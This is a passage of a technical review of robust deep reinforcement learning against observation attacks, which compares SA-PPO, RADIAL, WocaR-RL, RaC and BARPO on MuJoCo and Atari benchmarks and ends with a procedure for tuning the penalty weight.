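For a robot, the bounds give a box of possible mean actions. A sampled action is least likely when the mean is at the point in the box farthest from it, and most likely when the mean is at the nearest point. RADIAL chooses the farthest or nearest point separately for each sampled action, even if no single false observation could produce all the chosen points, so it can overstate the harm.

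The full training loss is κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the worst-case loss. A larger κ means less protection, the opposite of its meaning in SA-PPO. Oikarinen and colleagues used κ = 0.5 for the MuJoCo robots and 0.8 for DQN, which gives the worst-case loss a quarter of the ordinary loss's weight.

Under the MAD attack at a budget of 0.075, RADIAL-PPO scored 4,475 on Walker2d and SA-PPO scored 3,264. Their scores on Hopper were close, at 3,252 and 3,165. On HalfCheetah, at a budget of 0.15, SA-PPO scored slightly higher, with 4,173 to RADIAL-PPO's 4,009. MAD is a weak test for both methods, and the only other attack that Oikarinen and colleagues tried on these robots reduced scores by about as much.

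For DQN, using the worst-case loss directly worked badly. The agent scored 21.8 in Freeway and 9.9 in Pong without an attack, compared with 33.2 and 21 for RADIAL-DQN's overlap penalty. If a is the action taken, the overlap penalty for another action y is

max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) × max(0, upper limit of Q(y) − lower limit of Q(a) + margin)

where the margin is half the gap between the two Q values. Suppose the action taken has a Q value of 2.0, two others have 1.9 and 1.2, and an attack can move each value by 0.3. The penalty is 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 for the action worth 1.9 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the one worth 1.2. The attacker can't actually make the agent choose the action worth 1.2, but RADIAL widens the safety margin there because a mistake would be expensive. With the same bounds, SA-DQN's hinge loss depends only on the action worth 1.9, where a mistake costs almost nothing.

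The size of the margin strongly affects the return. In RoadRunner, the clean return was 44,495 with a margin of half the gap, 20,385 with a quarter and 4,870 with three-quarters. The three-quarters agent also scored exactly 4,870 at every attack strength, which suggests that it had stopped reacting to the screen. RADIAL-DQN therefore has two settings that can ruin training, κ and the margin.

### WocaR-RL: the value of an action under later attacks

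RADIAL's advantages describe what happens if no further attacks follow, which can be misleading. In the earlier fork example, later attacks cut the bridge path's value from 9 points to 4, while the safe path stays at 6. RADIAL still treats a push towards the safe path as harmful.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, proposed a method that allows for later attacks. Worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL) trains an extra critic, Q_w, to estimate an action's value when the attacker interferes at every later step. For each stored experience (s, a, r, s′), the target is

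r + γ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′)

where A(s′) contains every action that a false observation could make the agent take at s′. The records come from ordinary episodes, so nobody has to run or train an attacker.

Convex relaxation gives the set A(s′). For DQN, the set contains every action that the bounds can't rule out, much as in the greedy worst-case reward test. For PPO, it is the box between the lower and upper limits on the mean action, and training searches this box for the worst action with 50 steps of gradient descent. The search took 18 per cent of the training time.

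Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this update with the exact set converges to the value under the strongest attack. If relaxation adds actions that no attack can cause, the result is a lower bound on that value. The proof doesn't cover errors in the neural network or the gradient search. In practice, the estimates on Walker2d and Ant rose and fell with the actual return under PA-AD.

WocaR-PPO adds w × Q_w(s, a) to the advantage in PPO's objective, where w is a weight. At the fork, the bridge path has a combined value of 9 + 4w and the safe path 6 + 6w, so the agent prefers the safe path once w exceeds 1.5. A smoothness penalty can make the agent's choices steadier, but it gives the agent no information about which path is more dangerous.

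The method also includes a smoothness penalty, weighted in each state by the gap between the highest and lowest Q values. In the two driving examples, this gap is 1 on the open road and 60 beside the wall, so a total variation distance of 0.2 gives penalties of 0.2 and 12, the same as RADIAL's losses. PPO has no ordinary Q network, so WocaR-PPO uses V(s) minus the lowest Q_w(s, a) as the weight. In Pong, one high-weight state showed the ball close to the agent's paddle.

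WocaR-DQN has an ordinary Q network, the worst-case critic, and a third network that chooses the actions. The third network's target is a weighted mix of ordinary and worst-case values. The printed algorithm seems to swap the two weights, because its schedule starts at zero, where the formula uses only the worst-case value. The schedule ends at 0.5, where the weights are equal and swapping them has no effect.

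The next table shows clean return, then the lowest return under five attacks, both from tests by Liang and colleagues. PA-ATLA is alternating training with PA-AD as the attacker.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
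| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO, the two methods that count harm, did better under attack than SA-PPO on all four robots, and WocaR-PPO did best. WocaR-PPO trained for 2 million steps on the first three robots, while RADIAL-PPO trained for 4 million and PA-ATLA for 5 million. The Atari results were closer. Under the PA-AD attack with a budget of 3/255, WocaR-DQN scored 754 in BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN 508 and SA-DQN 489. In RoadRunner, WocaR-DQN scored 8,239, RADIAL-DQN 1,290 and SA-DQN 5,516, compared with roughly 44,000 for each agent without an attack.

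Liang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Removing either the state weights or the smoothness penalty reduced robustness, but on Hopper, WocaR-PPO without the smoothness penalty still did better than the ATLA methods. They concluded that the worst-case values made the decisive contribution.

### Bounds that combine harm and smoothness

In 2026, Andam and colleagues argued instead that RADIAL and WocaR-RL each need the smoothness penalty. They derived a bound on lost return for each method combined with the penalty.

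Let G be the return lost to the strongest attack, D the average total variation distance over the states the agent normally visits, and M the largest absolute reward for one step. The corrected smoothness bound is G ≤ 2MD/(1 − γ)². For RADIAL, the bound becomes

G ≤ H/(1 − γ) + 2γA_max D/(1 − γ)²

where H is the average RADIAL loss (0.2 on the open road and 12 beside the wall) and A_max is the largest absolute advantage.

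The H term measures the harm from acting differently in states that the agent normally visits. An attack also pushes the agent into states it rarely visits, which H does not cover. The smoothness term limits the harm from this drift, which is a good reason to combine the two penalties. Another reason is that H relies on estimated advantages. If the agent has not learned that a mistake beside the wall is very harmful, RADIAL will hardly protect it there, but the smoothness penalty still will.

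The new bound is often looser than the old one, though, because its smoothness term is larger by a factor of γA_max/M. If rewards are at most 1 and the worst mistake lowers the return by 54 points, that factor is about 53. The bound shows what each penalty covers, but doesn't prove that using both gives a better guarantee.

The bound for WocaR-RL says less than it seems to. It combines −1/(1 − γ) times the average worst-case advantage with twice the smoothness bound. The worst-case advantage compares an action with what the agent would do under attack. A standard identity, which Andam and colleagues use elsewhere in their proofs, shows that its average over the agent's normal behaviour, divided by 1 − γ, is exactly G. If B is the smoothness bound, the new result therefore reads

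G ≤ −G + 2B

which is just G ≤ B again. The WocaR-RL term adds no information.

Another theorem in the same paper gives a better argument for the combination. It shows that each policy update raises attacked return by at least 1/(1 − γ) times the average worst-case advantage of the new policy's actions, measured with the old policy's critic, minus terms that grow with D and with the size of the update. Choosing actions with good worst-case values therefore raises attacked return, provided the policy is smooth enough.

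The worst-case critic, Q_w, probably also needs the policy to be smooth. If false observations can make the agent do almost anything at the next step, every current action appears to lead to a very bad outcome, and Q_w gives good and bad actions nearly the same value. A smoother policy limits what the attacker can make the agent do, so the values of good and bad actions differ more.

### RaC: adjusting the weight during training

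Andam and colleagues let the user state how much loss is tolerable, and training adjusts the penalty weight to match. This replaces choosing a fixed weight by trial and error. They call this family of methods RaC, for "robustness as a constraint".

RaC-SA is the version with only the smoothness penalty. The tolerated loss Δ is a fraction η of the current clean return, so with a clean return of 60 and η = 20 per cent, Δ is 12. Because nobody can measure the loss under the strongest attack directly, the algorithm uses the smoothness bound C = 2MD/(1 − γ)² in its place. After each round of training it updates the weight λ:

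λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − Δ))

where ν is a learning rate. If C is 15 and ν is 0.005, λ rises by 0.015. If C is 9, λ falls by the same amount. A fixed penalty weight is the special case in which λ never changes.

RaC-Radial works the same way but uses the combined RADIAL bound for C. RaC-Mono is based on the worst-case critic and has no tolerance setting. It requires that no update lower the return under attack, and λ rises when the theorem about successive updates can't guarantee this.

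The algorithm rescales the penalty's gradient to the same length as the return's gradient before multiplying it by λ, so the two have equal influence at λ = 1. It also caps λ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, and the user has to test which cap works best.

The cap on λ may matter more than the tolerance. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the clean return is at most 100, so a 20 per cent tolerance allows a loss of at most 20. C is within that limit only if D is below 0.001. The computed bounds for Zhang and colleagues' smoothed Hopper agent correspond to a D of about 0.2, which would make C about 4,000. Even at the lowest learning rate that Andam and colleagues tried, 0.00001, λ would rise by 0.04 per round and reach a cap of 1 after about 25 rounds, whereas training for 2 million steps takes nearly 1,000 rounds of the usual length.

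If this estimate is right, λ is at its cap for most of training and RaC-SA behaves much like a method with a fixed weight. Its advantage over the ordinary penalty could then come mostly from rescaling the gradient, which keeps the penalty from becoming too weak or too strong during training. Training with the rescaling but a constant λ would test this.

### The September 2026 test

Andam and colleagues compared eight methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Every agent trained for 2 million steps with the same small network. Each reported agent then faced 2,328 attackers, covering 776 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. Of these attackers, 1,296 used PA-AD, 600 used SA-RL and 432 used RS. The attacks on all eight methods took about 33,000 hours of processor time.

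The table gives the clean return, followed by the lowest return across the three attack types. "Smoothness" is the SA-PPO penalty with a fixed weight, and "WocaR-RL" is the worst-case term without the smoothness penalty that Liang and colleagues included.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
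| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL and smoothness | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL and smoothness | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,334 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding the smoothness penalty to RADIAL or WocaR-RL raised the return under attack in all six comparisons. The effect was most striking on Walker2d, where agents with only the smoothness penalty or only the WocaR-RL term lost over 90 per cent of their return, while the agent with both kept 4,444 of 4,800 points. On Hopper, the combinations did no better than the smoothness penalty alone, apart from a negligible difference of 22 points.

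The results for WocaR-RL alone conflict with the earlier finding that its worst-case values account for most of its benefit. The two studies used different networks and very different numbers of attackers (Liang and colleagues trained only 100 for each learned attack), and either difference could explain the conflict.

On each robot, a version of RaC had the highest attacked return, but no version was reliable on all three. RaC-SA did much better than the fixed smoothness penalty on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but on Hopper it had a slightly lower attacked return and a much lower clean return. RaC-Radial was best on Hopper and Walker2d, but it did worse under attack than RADIAL alone on HalfCheetah. RaC-Mono did poorly on Walker2d.

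The comparison may also have been unfair to the fixed smoothness penalty because its weights were too small. They ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried values up to 1 and RobustRLlib uses 0.3 on Walker2d. Under RS, the SA-PPO agent in the earlier tests scored 3,808 points on Walker2d, and the one here scored 803. If the programs scale the penalty in the same way, a larger fixed weight might have closed much of the gap to RaC-SA.

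How Andam and colleagues chose agents adds further uncertainty. They picked agents with high clean returns, dropped those that did badly against 40 RS attackers, then reported the one that did best in the full test. The reported result therefore partly reflects luck, and the RaC methods had more chances to get lucky because they had more settings to search. Each setting also had only three training seeds.

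Returns also varied widely between episodes. On Walker2d, the standard deviations for RaC-SA and RaC-Radial were above 1,300 under every type of attack. The agent with WocaR-RL and smoothness had a return under attack similar to that of RaC-Radial, but its standard deviation was at most 842, which may make it the better choice where a fall would do serious harm. The averages are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes, so an agent that fell in a fifth of its episodes could score almost as well as one that never fell.

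The number of attackers is a strength of the study. RS gave the lowest return for 13 of the 24 agents, SA-RL for 8 and PA-AD for 3. PA-AD did so for the fewest agents even though it accounted for more than half of the attackers and had been the strongest attack in most earlier tests. The study is still a preprint, and other researchers need to repeat these comparisons.

### Choosing a tolerance, and the cost

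Andam and colleagues also trained RaC-SA and RaC-Radial at three tolerances. This table gives their returns under RS alone:

| Robot and method | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
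| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

A tolerance of 20 per cent was the most consistent choice and never far from the best. The main results for RaC-SA use tolerances of 50 per cent on HalfCheetah, 20 on Hopper and 10 on Walker2d. Using 20 per cent everywhere would have lowered the score under RS by about 370 points on HalfCheetah and 290 on Walker2d.

The tolerance is a poor predictor of how much return an agent will lose. In the full test, the RaC-SA agent with a 50 per cent tolerance lost 4 per cent of its return, the one with 20 per cent lost 53 per cent, and the one with 10 per cent lost 33 per cent. The agents controlled different robots, but a working constraint should have kept all three within their limits. If λ was at its cap for most of training, the tolerance had little influence, and much of the variation in the table could be chance.

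RaC's extra training time is modest. RaC-SA took 2.5 hours per agent, compared with 2.2 for the fixed smoothness penalty, and RaC-Radial took 3.0, compared with 2.5 for RADIAL with smoothness. Tuning adds far more work, because RaC replaces the one fixed weight with a learning rate and cap for λ, plus a tolerance in RaC-SA and RaC-Radial. The values that Andam and colleagues list give 48 combinations for RaC-SA, compared with four weights for the ordinary penalty.

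## When the penalty raises or lowers clean return

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the smoothness penalty raised PPO's clean return on Humanoid by more than 20 per cent but lowered DQN's in Freeway by 12 per cent. A fall in clean return can have three causes, and each needs a different remedy:

- The best action changes between observations less than ε apart, so a policy that resists the attack has to give something up.
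- The penalty is heavier than it needs to be, and a smaller κ would raise clean return without lowering attacked return.
- Training has stopped at a poor policy, although a better one with an equally small penalty exists.

### When the best action has to switch

Suppose the state s is a single number, equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The best action is +1 if s is positive and −1 if it is negative, and a wrong action lowers the reward by the square of its distance from the best one. The attacker can shift the agent's reading of s by up to ε = 0.1.

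The agent's policy is a ramp of half-width w. Its action is s/w for a reading s between −w and w, and +1 or −1 outside that range. On the ramp, the action differs from the best action by 1 − |s|/w, so the mean squared error over all states is w/3.

The penalty is the square of the largest change in action that an attack can cause. If w is at least ε, this change is ε/w everywhere on the ramp and shrinks to zero over a distance of ε beyond each end. The mean of its square is

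ε²/w + ε³/(3w²)

An attacker does the most harm by shifting the reading towards the wrong side of zero. For these ramps, the mean squared error under attack equals the clean error plus the penalty plus ε.

| Half-width w | Clean error | Penalty | Attacked error | Loss at κ = 1 | Loss at κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sudden switch) | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.567 |
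| 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.300 |
| 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.027 | 0.260 | 0.160 | 0.242 |

Of these policies, κ = 1 selects the ramp with w = 0.2, which has the lowest attacked error of any ramp. This protection raises its clean error to 0.067. Setting κ to 4 selects w = 0.4, which has higher error than w = 0.2 both with and without an attack. The extra clean error therefore brings no added protection, and lowering κ would remove it.

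No choice of κ removes the conflict. A reading within 0.1 of zero can come from either side, so any policy that uses only the current reading has an attacked error of at least 0.2. But the conflict shrinks as the budget does. At κ = 1 the best half-width is 2ε and the clean error is 2ε/3, so a budget of 0.01 would give a clean error of only about 0.007.

The penalty lowers clean return modestly in this example because few states lie near the switch and a halfway action is only partly wrong. The loss would be much larger for a car that has to pass a tree on the left or the right, because the halfway action would steer it into the tree.

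### Training against the strongest attacker

The clearest evidence of training that stops at a poor policy comes from a different method. In December 2025, Li and colleagues trained PPO agents to maximise their return under the strongest attack, which they call adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO). This is not a smoothness penalty. ARPO ignores how far the action changes and trains the agent only on how well it does at the worst false observation:

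1. The agent collects experience from true observations, and the algorithm estimates advantages as usual.
2. For each state and the action taken there, a gradient search finds the false observation ŝ that lowers PPO's clipped objective most.
3. The policy trains on the probability of that action at ŝ instead of at s.

The table shows the clean return and the lowest return across six attacks for the median agent out of 17. The last three rows are variants explained below.

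| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| ARPO and ordinary loss | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | about 5,390 / 1,185 |
| BARPO alone | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
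| BARPO and ordinary loss | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

ARPO raised the lowest attacked return on every robot but cut clean return by 32 to 72 per cent. On Humanoid, clean return fell from 5,227 to 551. The agent earns 5 points for each step it stays upright, so the ARPO agent must usually have fallen within about 110 steps.

Robustness did not require these losses. ARPO is trained only for high return under attack, yet SA-PPO had a higher return under its worst attack on three of the four robots and a far higher clean return on all four. The ARPO agents had therefore not found the best policy for their own objective. On Hopper, the ARPO agent scored 3,156 under the critic attack, about 1,000 points more than with no attack. The attack only changes how the agent responds to each state, so a much better policy must have been possible.

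### Why training can get stuck

PPO improves a policy in small steps, so it can stop where no small change improves the objective. Li and colleagues prove that ARPO approaches such a stationary point, which need not be the best policy. They acknowledge that the proof assumes a smoothness that neural networks may lack. They also argue that a strong attacker creates more poor stationary points, and they illustrate this with an example that has two states and two actions.

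| | Reward | Chance that the next state is state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in state 1 | −0.45 | 0.30 |
| Wait in state 1 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Work in state 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Wait in state 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The discount factor is 0.9, and the attacker can show the agent either state at any time. The best policy is to work in both states, which has a value of 1.03 averaged over the two starting states. Waiting in both has a value of −0.65. Neither policy depends on the observation, so an attack can't affect either.

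With no attacker, an agent that always waits can improve gradually. Learning to work in state 2 raises its value from −0.65 to 0.23. Once it works there more than about 78 per cent of the time, the return from state 2 outweighs the loss from getting there, so it learns to work in state 1 too.

Under attack, this route is closed. When the agent starts to work in state 2, the attacker swaps the two observations. The agent then pays to work in state 1 and waits in state 2, which is worse than always waiting. The attacker can do nothing if the agent works equally often in both states, but then the value falls before it rises, as the Bellman equation shows:

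| Chance of working in each state | 0% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.65 | −0.93 | −0.71 | −0.12 | 1.03 |

An agent that always waits is therefore stuck. Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies ended at a poor stationary point of this kind.

In the same example, a smoothness penalty can trap training at a worse policy. Let training maximise the clean value minus κ times the squared difference between the chances of working in the two states, starting from an agent that always waits. When κ is 0.5, small steps lead to the best policy. When κ is 1, they stop at an agent that works 16 per cent of the time in state 2 and never in state 1, worth −0.60. The best policy incurs no penalty, but training has to pass through policies that do. Training without a penalty first avoids the trap, because the agent reaches the best policy and adding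 the penalty then doesn't move it away. This is one argument for starting the penalty late, as SA-DDPG and SA-DQN do.

The robot results fit this account but don't prove it, because some of the ARPO agents' poor performance may come from training against attacks that can't happen. The ARPO search makes the training attacker unrealistically strong by selecting the false observation based on the action the agent has already taken. A real attacker has to choose the false observation before the agent acts.

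### BARPO: a less targeted attacker

Li and colleagues' solution, bilevel ARPO (BARPO), trains the agent to act well under the false observation that changes the policy most, as measured by KL divergence. SA-PPO searches for the same observation but then trains the agent to change its action less there. BARPO does not penalise a change in action if the new action is just as good.

In the two-state example, BARPO's attacker always swaps the observations, whether or not this lowers the return, so the agent can learn to respond to the swapped observations and improve step by step until it always works. ARPO's attacker prevents this gradual improvement by swapping them only when that lowers the return.

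In all four robot tasks, BARPO had a higher clean return and a higher worst return under attack than ARPO, although its worst return under attack on Hopper was only 36 points higher. The full method adds BARPO's loss, multiplied by κ, to the ordinary PPO loss. Adding the ordinary loss raised BARPO's clean return on every robot, but reduced its worst return under attack on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

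Adding the ordinary loss to ARPO restored most or all of its lost clean return, so BARPO isn't needed to recover clean return. BARPO did better under attack, with a return of 3,181 on HalfCheetah compared with 1,086 for ARPO with the ordinary loss. On Humanoid, the full BARPO method scored 6,615 clean and at least 6,031 under four attacks, slightly more than SA-PPO's 6,315 and 5,889.

Li and colleagues call BARPO's lead statistically significant, based on how much returns vary between episodes of single agents. Variation between training runs and between studies matters more. On Ant, their SA-PPO agent scored 2,355 points under its worst attack, whereas the one that Liang and colleagues tested scored −1,296. BARPO's lead over SA-PPO is only 470 points on Ant, but about 1,700 points each on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and these larger leads are more likely to replicate.

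### Why clean return sometimes rises

The 2025 experiments also give a second set of clean returns for the ordinary smoothness penalty. The next table shows the change in clean return from ordinary PPO to SA-PPO in both sets. The earlier figures are from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests, except the Humanoid figure, which is from 2020.

| Robot and number of coordinates | Earlier tests | 2025 tests |
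|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 11 | 3,167 → 3,705 | 3,081 → 3,518 |
| Walker2d, 17 | 4,472 → 4,487 | 4,662 → 4,875 |
| HalfCheetah, 17 | 7,117 → 3,632 | 5,048 → 4,780 |
| Ant, 111 | 5,687 → 4,292 | 5,381 → 5,367 |
| Humanoid, 376 | 5,271 → 6,401 | 5,227 → 6,315 |

Clean return rose with the penalty on Hopper and Humanoid in both sets of tests, so chance is unlikely to explain those gains. It changed little on Walker2d both times. On HalfCheetah and Ant, it fell sharply in the earlier tests but hardly at all in the 2025 tests.

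The number of coordinates in a task is a poor guide to whether the penalty raises clean return, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that it helps when there are many. Humanoid fits their suggestion, but PPO gained nothing on Ant, which has 111 coordinates, and about 15 per cent on Hopper, which has only 11. With DDPG, the penalty raised clean return more on Walker2d than on Ant, even though Ant has more coordinates. Atari games have thousands of pixels, and the penalty brought little or no gain there.

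A better explanation for Hopper is that a smoother policy falls less often. In the 2020 tests, the ordinary agent's clean return had a standard deviation of 542 across episodes, compared with 2 for the relaxation-trained agent. The ordinary Walker2d agent was already steady, with a standard deviation of 38, so it had little to gain from smoothing.

Fewer falls can explain only part of the gain on Humanoid. Under random noise, the ordinary agent averaged 5,648 with a standard deviation of 87, so it probably didn't fall in those episodes. Preventing falls would then account for about 400 of the 1,100 to 1,350 points that the penalty added, and the rest probably came from better walking.

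A steadier policy doesn't always get a higher return. In a 2025 experiment on Ant, the penalty cut the standard deviation of return from 1,308 to 94 but left the average unchanged. The ordinary agent must therefore have had some episodes with higher returns than the smoothed agent typically got.

The penalty may also make training more reliable. SA-PPO did well on Humanoid even with settings that worked poorly for ordinary PPO, and Shen and colleagues' similar penalty reduced the variation between runs. A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked how much their results varied between runs, to judge whether the small gains were real. Zhang and colleagues plot this variation in the published version, but claim a consistent improvement only for attacked return.

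Li and colleagues theoretically link robustness to generalisation, which is how well a policy performs beyond the experience it trained on. They derive a limit on how sharply the return curves as the policy's weights change near a stationary point where noisy training can settle. The limit tightens as the return becomes less sensitive to false observations, and they treat a flatter return as a sign of better generalisation. The result relies on a local approximation and an assumption about training noise. It also concerns ARPO, whose agents still had low clean returns, and a policy in a flat region can perform poorly.

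On HalfCheetah, the penalty's effect is hard to separate from differences between training programs, because the agents trained without the penalty differ by over 2,000 points between the two sets of tests. The penalised agents scored 3,632 and 4,780, and the one in Andam and colleagues' tests scored 4,903. The fastest running may need sharper reactions than the penalty allows, in which case the penalty would lower a fast agent's score more than a slow one's. It can't strictly limit agents to these scores, though, since the agent that combined the penalty with memory and a learned attacker reached 6,157.

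### Blur, brightness and changes in the world

Many natural changes are far larger than the penalty's budget. Brightening a game screen by a tenth of the full scale changes each pixel by about 25/255, or 25 times the usual budget. Blurring can change some pixels even more. For example, a single white pixel on a black background drops from 255 to about 28 when blurring spreads it evenly over a 3 × 3 square. SA-DQN's protection in Pong failed at 5/255, so it may not extend to such changes, and Korkmaz's results with more natural changes are consistent with this.

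Some perturbations change the true state instead of the observation. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tested this in Overcooked, a cooking game in which the agent controls two characters who make and serve soup. Up to three extra items, such as onions and dishes, were placed in the kitchen at the start of each game. The paper used RADIAL-PPO as its example of an existing defence, so its results are only indirect evidence about the smoothness penalty.

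In an undisturbed kitchen, RADIAL-PPO scored 20 to 45 per cent less than ordinary PPO in all six layouts. With randomly placed items, it scored more than ordinary PPO in four layouts and less in two. Its best score with random items was 139, compared with 274 in the same layout undisturbed.

Wang and Liu gave the ordinary agents extra training, which may explain part of the difference in the undisturbed kitchen. RADIAL's budget was only 1/255, and an extra onion changes the agent's input by far more. With random items, PPO agents that had trained with varied starting kitchens scored between 151 and 243, while RADIAL-PPO scored between 40 and 139. In the undisturbed kitchen, the agents trained with varied kitchens stayed within about 9 per cent of ordinary PPO or did better. Training on the expected kind of change was much more useful here than training to resist tiny errors, although the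 tests favoured it by using the same kind of change.

The penalty also isn't designed for changes in dynamics, such as ice on a road or a heavier pole. Li and colleagues point out that a policy that gives similar actions for similar observations isn't necessarily robust to new dynamics.

A smoothness penalty can make an agent less robust to changes in dynamics. Suppose a pole's lean x becomes 1.5x − a after each step, and the agent pushes with a = kx. An agent with k = 1.5 removes the lean in one step, and a smoother agent with k = 1 halves it. If a heavier pole changes the rule to 2.2x − a, the agent with k = 1.5 still reduces the lean by 30 per cent per step, but the smoother agent lets it grow by 20 per cent per step until the pole falls. Anyone who expects the dynamics to change should therefore test for that separately.

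### Choosing κ by hand

A sensible choice of κ weighs clean return against attacked return, and takes account of how much both vary between runs.

1. Decide how much each return matters before training. If a share p of episodes will be attacked, the expected return is (1 − p) × clean return + p × attacked return. Where a single failure is unacceptable, set a minimum attacked return instead and choose the highest clean return that meets it.

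2. Train ordinary agents and agents with several values of κ, each about three times the last. For PPO, 0.003 to 1 is a reasonable range. DDPG's range depends on the scale of the returns. Keep ε, the schedule and the number of training steps the same throughout.

3. Train several agents at each κ. If clean returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 600, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 380. A gap of 300 points would then mean little. With 17 runs each, the standard error falls to about 200.

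4. Attack every agent with the same set of attacks, and average the clean return and the lowest attacked return over the runs at each κ. MAD and RS are cheap enough for this stage, but MAD alone is not enough.

5. Discard any κ that does worse on both returns than another κ, then compare the rest using the rule from step 1.

Li and colleagues report results for three values of κ that illustrate the comparison. Their κ weights BARPO's loss rather than a smoothness penalty, but the calculation is the same. Each entry gives the clean return, then the lowest attacked return.

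| κ | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,151 / 959 | 5,133 / 749 | 5,596 / 439 |
| 0.3 | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,557 / 1,413 |
| 1 | 3,636 / 1,083 | 3,843 / 3,436 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

On Hopper, a penalty of 0.3 gives the highest return both with and without attack. On HalfCheetah, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers clean return by 296 points and raises return under attack by 2,432, so average return improves if more than 11 per cent of episodes are attacked. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 lowers clean return by another 994 points and adds only 255 under attack, so average return improves only if more than 80 per cent of episodes are attacked. On Ant, 0.3 is best if between 4 and 27 per cent of episodes are attacked, and 1 is best above that.

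6. Train new agents at the chosen κ with fresh random seeds, and test them with SA-RL and PA-AD as well. The winning κ probably had some luck in the first comparison, so only the new results give a fair estimate.

7. If clean return is still too low, find out why before changing anything else. When a smaller κ raises both returns, the penalty was too heavy. Otherwise, take a trained ordinary agent and continue its training with the same penalty. If it ends with a higher clean return and no larger penalty, the original training had stopped at a poor policy, and a later or slower start to the penalty should help. If neither change helps, check whether the lost reward comes mainly from states where the ordinary agent's best action changes within ε. In that case the task itself is the likely cause, and a more accurate sensor, which justifies a smaller ε, or a policy with memory will do more good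 than further tuning.
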